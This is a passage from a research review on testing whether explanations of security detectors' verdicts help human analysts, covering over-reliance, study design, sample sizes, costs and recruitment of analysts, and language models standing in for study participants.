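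About two-thirds of the participants in Kaur and colleagues' survey rated the model as ready for use. Only 5.6% could accurately describe the scores in the explanation of a single prediction, and 54.6% did not understand them at all. People with more experience read the charts more accurately and were more reluctant to deploy the model. Participants also read the additive model's charts more accurately than the SHAP charts. Training and better displays could therefore reduce the problem, though the participants had already received a tutorial.

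### Accepting the wrong answers

Misplaced trust is easy to miss in a study that reports only overall accuracy. Suppose a detector labels each alert "attack" or "harmless" and is right on 80 of 100 alerts. Without explanations, an analyst accepts 85% of its right verdicts and 40% of its wrong ones. With explanations, the analyst accepts 95% of the right verdicts and 80% of the wrong ones. Since there are only two labels, an analyst who rejects a wrong verdict reaches the right answer, so the analyst is right on 80 alerts in both cases.

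| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts accepted | 68 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Wrong verdicts accepted | 8 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Wrong verdicts rejected | 12 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Correct decisions | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |

With the explanations, accuracy stays at 80%, but the analyst accepts 16 of the detector's errors instead of 8. If the detector's errors are all attacks that it labelled harmless, the analyst now misses twice as many attacks. The analyst also wrongly overrules eight fewer correct verdicts, but that benefit may be far too small to justify the extra missed attacks.

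The result also depends on the detector. Let $p$ be the share of verdicts that are right, and let $\Delta_r$ and $\Delta_w$ be the increases in how often the analyst accepts right and wrong verdicts. The change in accuracy is

$$p\,\Delta_r - (1-p)\,\Delta_w$$

In the example, the change in accuracy is 0.8 × 0.10 − 0.2 × 0.40 = 0. If the analyst behaved the same way with other detectors, explanations would raise accuracy by 5 percentage points when the detector was right on 90 alerts and lower it by 10 points when it was right on 60. Researchers who test explanations mostly on cases the model gets right can therefore find a benefit that comes entirely from people deferring to the model.

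Earlier experiments may have reported that explanations helped because the explanations persuaded people to defer to an AI that was more accurate than they were. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, list eight results in which explanations improved people's performance, and in every case the AI alone would have done better than the people it was helping. When the task was to detect fake hotel reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. Anything that persuaded people to defer to the AI would have raised their accuracy.

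Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law-school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Each group had about 100 people, and one group for each task saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. For the reviews, participants earned an extra bonus if they were right more than 90% of the time, a rate they could not reach by accepting every AI answer.

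On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time on their own, 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlighted words. On the other two tasks, too, adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing the AI's answer and confidence alone. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining only the AI's answer tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong, much as in the worked example.

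The book reviews were an exception, because explanations improved people's performance on them by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned to rely on the AI less because most of its mistakes on this task were obvious. But the AI was wrong on only eight of the 50 reviews, and a few unusual ones could have produced the difference.

The researchers also tested explanations that one of them had written or condensed by hand, with an argument for the alternative answer when the AI was unsure. Accuracy still didn't improve significantly, but more people rated the AI's assistance useful on all three tasks, so asking only for opinions would have made the explanations look successful. On the beer reviews, 70% rated the assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence. The figures were 65% and 49% for the book reviews, and 63% and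 45% for the logic questions.

People can trust a model more because an explanation hides its faults. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants trusted a biased model almost ten times more when shown misleading explanations than when shown truthful ones that revealed the bias.

### What security practitioners say and do

Security staff might be harder to mislead, because checking alerts is their job. One practitioner interviewed by Mink and colleagues did not know anyone who acted on an alert without investigating it first. The interviews are good evidence of what practitioners want, but weaker evidence that any explanation would help them.

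Of the 18 practitioners, 15 thought highlighting the most important features would be helpful, and 16 thought the same of similar past examples. Most were giving an opinion on something they had never used, since only three had previously come across highlighted features in a security tool and only three had come across similar examples.

The participants were also responding to unusually clear examples. To illustrate highlighted features, Mink and colleagues used a file that a model had labelled malicious because it contacted servers known to control malware, which is close to a reason an analyst could act on. A real feature attribution may instead rank the average position of the images in a PDF highest.

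Bhusal and colleagues ran a more realistic but very small test, showing real attributions to two experts. The expert on network logs needed help understanding the colours and wanted to know how confident each method was in its ranking. The malware expert had wanted to discard any list that wasn't headed by the average image position, but was still intrigued by a feature in SHAP's list, the dots in the author field. The expert had never thought of this feature as a sign of malware. It could be a useful discovery or an artefact, and the expert asked for examples in which it had helped.

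The most direct evidence of what analysts do comes from a tool in daily use. For *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations* (2022), Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues added SHAP explanations to the software that an established team of 11 analysts at a large company used to decide whether alerts about suspicious files needed further action. The researchers automatically recorded the analysts' clicks and other actions for 36 days before the change and 43 days after it.

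During that time, the classifier triggered 2,834 alerts, and the analysts promoted 17 of them to events for deeper investigation. Analysts opened the older explanation display for two of the nine events before the change, and the new one for two of the eight events after it. Only one of the 11 analysts answered a survey about trust and satisfaction.

Nyre-Yu and colleagues concluded that understanding the model did not help analysts sort alerts, contrary to what they had assumed. The analysts got most of what they needed from other tools and didn't normally question the classifier's output. Checking why one of several detectors had produced its result was not an efficient use of their time.

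That conclusion is plausible, but the display was also hard to find. It was in a collapsible menu in a separate program, and some analysts had missed the training session. It's difficult to tell from this deployment whether the analysts would have ignored the same explanations on their main screen.

The study also cannot show whether the explanations changed the quality of decisions. According to its abstract, they did not improve accuracy, but the published results record only whether analysts agreed with the classifier, not whether they were right. Analysts agreed with the classifier on 15 of the 16 events for which it gave a definite verdict. The detailed results also leave out the alerts that analysts did not promote, which could include attacks dismissed because of a misleading explanation.

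Nyre-Yu and colleagues then interviewed three people who maintained the models. These maintainers were more interested. Their work included finding wrong predictions and deciding which files to add to the training data, so they had a reason to ask how the model worked. All three wanted the display to show the model's confidence. This fits the distinction between users and designers, although three people from one organisation can't show that it holds elsewhere.

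### Studies in security operations centres in 2026

Research has since moved closer to analysts' real work. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, every participant sorted alerts with each of four explanation strategies. The alerts came from an anonymised dataset based on internal threat intelligence, with artificially generated harmless events as false alarms. The study measured how accurately and quickly participants made decisions, as well as their mental workload and trust, which allows a comparison of their opinions with their performance.

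The experiment also counted decision reversals, where a participant changed an initial judgement after reading the explanation. A reversal shows that the explanation had an influence, but the count does not distinguish a corrected mistake from a new one. In the worked example, an analyst who begins to accept eight more wrong verdicts would produce eight reversals, all harmful. The AI's recommendations came from a fixed template, so they were consistent across participants. The experiment therefore tests how analysts respond to different styles of explanation, and is weaker evidence about attributions computed from a trained detector.

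*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes 14 months of fieldwork in the security operations centre of a higher-education institution. Two doctoral students joined the centre as analysts and helped create an AI companion, a language-model agent that investigates an alert by itself and recommends what to do. The other analysts could use it on live alerts during the last four months.

The researchers asked whether analysts would rely on the companion's recommendations to close alerts and whether they would try to change how it worked. Four months of everyday use can reveal problems that wouldn't appear in an hour in a laboratory, such as analysts losing interest. But the analysts chose when to use the companion. If they used it mainly for difficult alerts, comparing those with the alerts they handled alone could make it look slow and unreliable, even if it helped every time.

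There is still little evidence on over-reliance in security. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) notes that few empirical studies examine how signals such as a model's confidence affect analysts' decisions, particularly when one kind of error is much more serious than the other, as with missed attacks and false alarms. It also observes that designers of human-in-the-loop systems often assume that showing analysts an output or an explanation is enough. The experiments by Bansal and colleagues give good reason to doubt this, but they tested people reading reviews, who had much less background information and much less at stake than security analysts.

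### The design of a study that would count

A convincing study needs participants who do the job the explanation is meant to support. Incident responders and model maintainers at the same company had different uses for the same display, so results from one group may not apply to the other.

The cases should be real alerts whose true causes the researchers have established, and the detector should be wrong on some of them, in both directions. Choosing how many errors to include is difficult. If a detector is right 99% of the time, a natural sample of 100 alerts contains about one error, far too few to measure over-reliance. Adding errors solves that problem, but analysts may notice and become more suspicious than they would be at work, as participants may have done with the book reviews.

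Researchers can partly correct for this by measuring how often analysts accept right and wrong verdicts, then using the detector's real error rate to calculate overall accuracy. The calculation assumes that analysts would accept the same shares of right and wrong verdicts if errors were rarer. Researchers could test this assumption with a second group that sees fewer errors.

Every group that uses the detector should see its verdict and confidence. The groups then differ in what else they see:

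| Comparison | What it tests |
|---|---|
| No detector, or verdict and confidence | Whether the detector helps at all |
| Verdict and confidence, or explanation as well | Whether the explanation adds anything |
| Real explanation, or random explanation | Whether it matters which features the explanation marks |
| Real explanation, or one made without the detector | Whether information about the detector matters |

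The random explanations should mark as many features as the real ones and look the same on screen. If both kinds improve decisions equally, the benefit probably comes from making analysts look at the alert for longer. If both make analysts accept more wrong verdicts, seeing any explanation at all is increasing their trust. Without a group that sees random explanations, a researcher could easily credit the explanation method for an effect that any highlighting would produce.

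For the last comparison, a security expert could list features that are suspicious in general, or a program without access to the detector could mark them. Nguyen and colleagues did something similar with their heatmap of the most eye-catching object.

The researchers should measure performance as the main outcome and report it separately for right and wrong verdicts. They should also record the time taken and decide before the study how much worse it is to miss an attack than to investigate a false alarm. Analysts' opinions are worth collecting, because analysts may refuse to use a tool they dislike, but these opinions should not count as evidence that the tool improves decisions.

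The explanation should appear on the screen where analysts normally work, and they should be free to ignore it. The comparison should include every alert, whether or not anyone opened the explanation. Nyre-Yu and colleagues compared the four events for which analysts had opened an explanation, and found that the average time to close them rose from 85 to 724 minutes. They acknowledge that one event, which stayed open for almost a day, accounts for most of the increase. Such a comparison could mislead even with hundreds of events, because analysts may open explanations mainly when an alert is already difficult.

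Asking analysts for a verdict before they see the detector's lets researchers tell which way each person changed their mind, but it can also improve the decisions themselves. Buçinca and colleagues report an earlier experiment in which people performed best when they had to make a preliminary decision first. Researchers should use this procedure only if analysts would also follow it at work, or else test it in a separate group.

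### What performance cannot show about faithfulness

Even a well-designed study of this kind would measure whether an explanation is useful, not whether it is faithful to the detector. An explanation that marks the dangerous call in a piece of code can help an analyst find the flaw even if the detector relied on untidy formatting. It would then beat random marks and reduce the number of errors analysts accept, despite being wrong about the detector. The group given explanations made without the detector would expose this possibility but couldn't confirm it. Equal results wouldn't show that an explanation was unfaithful, because a faithful one could work just as well as an expert's list.

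A bad result is just as ambiguous, because even a faithful explanation can fail to help analysts. They may not open it, as most did not in the deployment by Nyre-Yu and colleagues, or they may misread it, as many of the data scientists did. They may also understand it correctly but find that it describes an artefact, which tells them little about the alert they are investigating.

Asking people to predict the detector's output comes closer, because researchers can compare the predictions with what the detector does. But *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* describes even this test as a move away from internal faithfulness and towards usefulness. People can predict the output correctly from a feature that tends to occur with the one the detector uses. If stray formatting tokens and a certain project name always appear in the same files, an explanation that marks the project name will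 let people predict the output accurately for those files, even if the detector relies on the tokens. To find out which one it relies on, a researcher has to change one without the other and run the detector again.

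## What expert studies cost and what could stand in for them

Testing whether analysts decide better with an explanation takes hours of their working time, whereas changing an input and rerunning a detector takes seconds. The cost of a study with analysts depends mainly on how many it needs.

### How many analysts a study needs

Researchers usually standardise the effect they hope to find as $d$, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. If explanations raise analysts' average accuracy by 10 percentage points and the standard deviation between analysts is about 20 points, $d$ is 0.5, by convention a medium effect.

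Suppose one group works with explanations and another without. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

people. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80%. A medium effect takes 63 people per group, or 126 in all. Halving the effect quadruples the number, so a difference of 5 points would take about 500 people. A researcher who tests only for an improvement can manage with 50 per group, but that test cannot detect harm, and explanations sometimes do harm.

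A study needs far fewer analysts if each one works under both conditions, because it then compares each analyst's two scores rather than the scores of analysts who differ in skill. The total number of analysts needed becomes $15.7(1-c)/d^2$, where $c$ is the correlation between a person's scores in the two conditions.

| Design | Analysts needed to detect 10 points | Smallest difference 8 analysts can detect |
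|---|---|---|
| Two separate groups | 126 | 48 points |
| Everyone under both conditions, $c = 0.5$ | 32 | 23 points |
| Everyone under both conditions, $c = 0.8$ | 13 | 15 points |

A more exact calculation adds two people to each number in the middle column, and the last column already allows for the small sample. A study with eight participants, the median in the security studies that Nadeem and colleagues found, could detect only very large effects. In the shared design, people who have just seen explanations may apply what they learned to the alerts without them, so researchers have to vary the order and use different alerts in each condition.

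*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* shows that a small sample can be enough to detect a difference between explanations when each participant tries every kind. Its 24 participants each judged four alerts with each of four kinds of explanation. They were right 65% of the time with confidence bars alone and 82% of the time with a bar and an optional written reason, a statistically significant difference.

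Four alerts per condition is very few, though. If an analyst is right 75% of the time in the long run, their scores would vary by about 22 percentage points by chance alone, and using 16 alerts per condition would halve that. Participants took about 19 seconds per alert, so all 16 judgements took about five minutes. Real alerts take longer, but adding alerts is still a cheaper way to reduce noise than adding analysts, until most of the remaining variation comes from differences between analysts.

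### The price of two hours

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Information Security Analysts* profile gives a median wage of $62.11 an hour in May 2025, so two hours of one analyst's time cost about $124. Training can cost far more than the test. Nadeem and colleagues mention a tool that takes a full day to get used to, and eight hours of training before a two-hour test would multiply the wage bill by five.

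| Study | Analysts | Two-hour test | With a day's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The median security study | 8 | $1,000 | $5,000 |
| One explanation method, everyone under both conditions | 32 | $4,000 | $19,900 |
| One explanation method, two separate groups | 126 | $15,700 | $78,300 |
| Six methods on four detectors, separate groups | 1,764 | $219,000 | $1.1 million |

The last row applies the same standard to the comparison that Warnecke and colleagues made with metrics. Each of the four detectors needs one group for each of the six methods and one group with no explanation, which makes 28 groups of 63, or 1,764 people. That is almost 1% of the number of information security analysts' jobs in the United States (192,900). A seventh method would need another 252 people.

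These figures leave out employers' overheads, the researchers' own salaries and the work of preparing alerts with known answers, which in the study of 24 participants included having two senior analysts check the labels. But even at double the wage, the two-group study without the training day would cost about $31,000, which many research grants could cover. Money is therefore probably not a serious obstacle to testing one method properly, though it is to testing every method on every detector.

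### Finding the analysts

Experts can be hard to recruit even when they are paid. *Sorry for bugging you so much* (2025), a laboratory study of professional software developers, paid participants €285 for five hours. It stopped recruiting at 30 people because no one else willing to take part had registered. Security analysts are probably even harder to recruit, since there are far fewer of them than developers.

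Personal contacts matter more than payment. For *An Interview Study on Third-Party Cyber Threat Hunting Processes* (2024), researchers approached 17 government threat hunters they knew, and 10 agreed to take part without pay. When they wrote to analysts at other agencies, they got one response. *Experiences and Lessons Learned Creating and Validating Concept Inventories for Cybersecurity* (2020) reports a response rate of about 1% when researchers asked teachers they didn't know for help in testing students. If analysts responded at these rates, recruiting 126 would take about 214 acquaintances or 12,600 emails to strangers.

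Six of the 11 threat hunters in the final sample had worked with one of the researchers, as a peer, a subordinate or a manager. People may be kind about a colleague's tool, which is another reason to score the hunters' decisions instead of asking for their opinions.

Recruitment is slow too. Finding 15 managers of security awareness programmes for *What Keeps People Secure is That They Met The Security Team* (2024) took from May to September 2023, and three others dropped out for lack of time. *Human Factors in Security Research* (2021), a review of a decade of studies, notes that heavy workloads make experts less willing to take part and that researchers have no established way of recruiting them.

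Confidentiality can exclude the most relevant people from a study. *Batten the Hatches* (2026) interviewed other naval personnel because dedicated military cyber officers could not discuss their jobs in unclassified settings. For an experiment with real alerts, the employer has to release data as well as staff. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) drew its 25 interviewees from 17 organisations. An experiment with a similar sample might need 17 separate agreements, or artificial alerts that all participants are allowed to see.

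Ethics review adds delay and sometimes rules out payment. The researchers did not pay the threat hunters and the naval personnel, who were their colleagues, to avoid a conflict of interest. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* proposes a study with 25 students and 15 practitioners but leaves it for future work, citing "resource and IRB limitations" (an IRB, or institutional review board, is the committee that approves research on people).

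Embedding researchers in a security operations centre solves some of these problems, but a single centre may have too few analysts for an experiment. The university centre in *It is Not Yet Another Tool* had between 10 and 20 student analysts at any time and two full-time ones. Even if all of them had taken part, there would have been at most 22 participants, fewer than the 32 needed to detect a medium effect.

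### Students and lay participants

Students are much easier to find. More than 60 applied to take part in *Toss If Perishable* (2026), a study of cybersecurity training. The researchers wanted people similar to entry-level analysts, so they chose the 25 with the most relevant courses, certificates or work experience.

Students are a reasonable substitute for analysts on some tasks, because the line between the two isn't always sharp. Most of the analysts in the university operations centre were students who sorted live alerts. But they also knew the organisation's systems, users and recurring false alarms, which a student in a laboratory doesn't. The explanation "unusual login time" may be useless to the laboratory student but decisive for someone who knows that the account belongs to a night-shift nurse.

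Students may also respond differently from analysts to the same display. The study of explanation styles had 24 participants, of whom 12 were security analysts and 12 were graduate students with a security background. The students tended to trust written reasons too much, while the analysts preferred structured explanations. With such small groups, this is a hint at most, but it concerns over-reliance, the error that matters most here. If only students had taken part, the study might have exaggerated the danger of written reasons for experienced staff.

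Lay participants can still show whether people misread a chart or overlook a button, but not whether a highlighted function call helps someone find a flaw in code, because they could not find the flaw whatever explanation they were given.

### Proxy tasks, counts and reviewers

Nadeem and colleagues suggest several ways to save experts' time. One is to develop proxy tasks, which are simpler than the real job and have clear right answers. In their experiment with botnet traffic, they use a reader's ability to predict the model's output on a new connection as a simple estimate of an explanation's usefulness. A reader can do this very easily with a nine-node decision tree by following the branches. It is difficult with explanations from SHAP and LIME, because they don't show how a slight change in a feature would affect the output.

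A reader who can predict a model's output has understood part of the model, but the proxy task doesn't measure whether the model is worth understanding. Once Nadeem and colleagues removed the two artefacts, the tree's accuracy, averaged over the two classes, fell to 58.1%, when guessing would give 50%. The model that was harder to predict still reached 74.4%. An analyst using the tree would do very well on the proxy task but badly at catching botnets. Buçinca and colleagues found, using decisions about meals, that preferences can also reverse between a proxy task and the real decision.

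Another proposal is to design metrics that account for human cognition. Nadeem and colleagues cite work by Islam and colleagues that measures an explanation's complexity in "cognitive chunks", the pieces of information that a reader handles as single units. This improves on sparsity, which treats every feature alike. The experiments on explanation length partly support the idea, since the effect depended on the kind of complexity.

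The number of chunks depends on the reader. Permission to send texts, permission to read the phone's state and a lookup of the SIM card's country are three separate facts to a novice, but may be one familiar pattern to an analyst who has seen premium-rate fraud. To count correctly, a program would need information about what the analyst already knows. Even a correct count measures only effort, so an explanation that marked only the touchscreen would get an excellent score.

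A usability review would be the easiest proposal to adopt. Some conferences already have reviewers install and run the software that accompanies a paper, and Nadeem and colleagues suggest that these reviewers could also judge whether a tool is usable when no practitioners are available. The reviewers would be outsiders using the tool for the first time, which its developers cannot do. If a fault in the display confuses half of all users, there is an 88% chance that at least one of three reviewers will run into it. For a fault that confuses one user in five, the chance is 49%.

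The reviewers are usually researchers, so they resemble model designers more than analysts. A usability review also collects opinions rather than testing performance. Conferences could partly fix this by giving reviewers ten alerts with known answers, including a few that the detector gets wrong. Scores from three people would be far too few to compare methods, but they could reveal that reviewers accept every wrong verdict.

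### Language models as participants

A language model can stand in for a study participant for a few cents, at any hour, and without recruitment. In *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024) used seven models as participants to repeat an earlier study comparing two kinds of explanation. The models reproduced most of its conclusions, though the results varied from model to model.

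In a later, broader test, *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, November 2026) ran 14 models through adapted versions of five explanation studies and checked whether the results came out in the same order as with people.

| What the explanations were for | Original participants | What the models had to reproduce | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a film | Non-experts | Order of six explanations | 0.76 |
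| Learning a rule | Non-experts | Order of three conditions | 0.71 |
| Deciding when to rely on an AI | Non-experts | Order of three conditions | 0.67 |
| Improving a classifier | 70 healthcare professionals | Order of three explanations | 0.57 |
| Acting on advice after a refused loan | Non-experts | Preference for less demanding plans | 0.51 |

The overall average of 0.65 is hard to interpret. Three conditions can be ranked in only six ways, and half of those rankings give a correlation of 0.5 or more, so a model that answered at random would often appear to agree with people. The loan figure measures how strongly the models preferred less demanding plans. People preferred those plans only moderately, so a model that imitated people perfectly would not score 1.

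The study with professionals is the closest to security, and the models agreed with people less there than in the other three studies that compared orders. Six of the 14 models reproduced the professionals' order exactly, but Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Claude 4.8 Opus scored −0.50. Both had reproduced the order perfectly in the studies on learning a rule and relying on an AI, so doing well on one task did not mean doing well on another. Later models may do better, but capability alone doesn't seem to be enough, since the small GPT-5 mini agreed with people more closely overall than GPT-5.5 did.

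Kenny and colleagues also dropped a text version of the reliance study from their main results because the models were already so accurate without explanations that there was little room for improvement. The same could easily happen in security, where a model that recognises malware unaided is a poor substitute for an analyst who needs the explanation.

Evidence from outside explanation research is more worrying. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews a replication of 156 published experiments. Language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant with people. Suppose a developer has ten explanation methods, three of which help. At those rates, simulated participants would approve 2.4 of the three useful methods and 5.8 of the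 seven useless ones. About 30% of the approved methods would be useful, the same share as before the test, so the test would be worthless. However, the 83% is an upper limit that depends on the model, and some of the effects that were not significant with people may have been real but small.

*Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) reports that, in the same replication effort, GPT-4 reproduced only 46% to 63% of interaction effects, where the influence of one factor depends on another. Over-reliance is such an effect, because the explanation helps when the detector is right and harms when it is wrong.

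Simulated people also make too few of the mistakes that real people make. *What Would GPT Click* (2026) compared real and simulated participants in a simple test of where users first click on a page, and found that the simulation could miss wrong areas that many real people chose. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, found signs of bias and a lack of depth when they compared GPT-4o with 30 people. A study of explanations needs participants who make human mistakes, since its main purpose is to learn when analysts accept a wrong verdict.

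Giving the model more information about each person helps less than one might expect. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built simulated copies of real people from their answers to more than 500 questions, then put new questions to both. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between people's answers and their copies' answers averaged 0.20. The copies' average answer differed from the people's by 0.352 standard deviations. The square of that, 0.12, is about the squared error one would expect when estimating the average from eight randomly chosen people, though Peng and colleagues round the eight to ten. Adding more copies doesn't reduce this error, because they share a bias. Comparisons between two explanations may be more accurate, since a bias that affects both equally cancels out.

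A sounder use combines a few people with many simulated ones. In its simplest form, this statistical calibration estimates an average as

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \hat y_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - \hat y_i)$$

The first term is the average of $N$ simulated answers, $\hat y$. The second term corrects this average using the average gap between real and simulated answers for $n$ people who took the same test. If those people are a fair sample, the model's bias cancels.

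How far simulation can reduce the number of people a study needs depends on how well it predicts individuals' answers. With plenty of simulated answers and the best weighting of simulated and human answers, the number falls by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation between them. A correlation of 0.20 would reduce it by 4%, from 126 analysts to 121. Halving it would take a correlation of about 0.71. Hullman and colleagues also warn that the gains may be modest when people's behaviour varies a lot.

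For now, simulated participants are most useful before the real study. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) uses the models' reasoning to find questions that different groups of people might interpret differently, then corrects the questions before anyone answers them. If a simulated analyst takes a red bar to mean "malicious" when it means "evidence against", a researcher can check the legend with little effort.

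### A staged plan

None of these substitutes can replace experts, but together they can reduce the number of methods that experts have to test. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, calls it essential to verify faithfulness before testing people, so that unfaithful explanations don't trick them, and reports that most experiments don't do so thoroughly. A plan for one detector could run as follows:

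1. A program discards methods that are plainly broken. They return empty lists for many inputs, take an hour per file, ignore the network's weights or do no better than random marks.
2. Where facts exist, researchers check the remaining methods against them. Planted triggers test faithfulness, while labelled lines and crashes found by fuzzing test whether a method points to the flaw.
3. Simulated participants, students and outside reviewers try out the display and the instructions. Researchers use this stage to repair the study and don't eliminate any methods on the strength of it.
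4. Analysts judge alerts with the two or three methods that are left, with random marks, and with only the detector's verdict and confidence.

With two methods left, the last stage has four conditions, and the earlier stages use mostly computing time. This saves a lot compared with testing all six methods, but it relies on the first two stages keeping the right methods.

The main objection to this plan is that if metrics predict usefulness poorly, a filter made of metrics may discard the most useful method. On two of the image tasks that Colin and colleagues used, a developer who kept only the methods with the best Deletion scores would have sent some of the least useful ones to the experts. The experts could not have noticed the mistake, because they would never have seen the discarded methods.

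A lenient filter reduces the risk. It should remove methods that fail outright but not rank the rest by small differences in score. The standard should also depend on who will read the explanation. An unfaithful method is no use to a designer looking for artefacts, but it could still help an analyst if it reliably marks the dangerous line. Such a method should be included in the expert study, provided the display doesn't present its marks as the detector's reasons.

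Researchers can measure the remaining risk by adding a rejected method to each expert study. They should choose it at random, since otherwise they will tend to pick one that looks good. The study then has five conditions, four of which are compared with the fifth, the detector's verdict alone. If researchers divide the 5% significance level among these four comparisons, and analysts' scores in different conditions have a correlation of 0.5, they need about 45 analysts to detect a medium effect. Paying each analyst for two hours would cost about $5,600 in wages, or $28,000 with a day's training.

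If a rejected method helps analysts as much as the methods that passed the filter, researchers should repeat the test and, if the result holds, change the filter. Finding that rejected methods don't help is weaker evidence that the filter works. Suppose ten studies each test one rejected method and find no benefit. If each study has a one-in-five chance of missing a medium-sized benefit, up to about a third of all rejected methods could still be useful. To reduce that uncertainty much further, laboratories would have to pool their results, which they could do only if they published the scores of the methods they rejected as well as those they kept.
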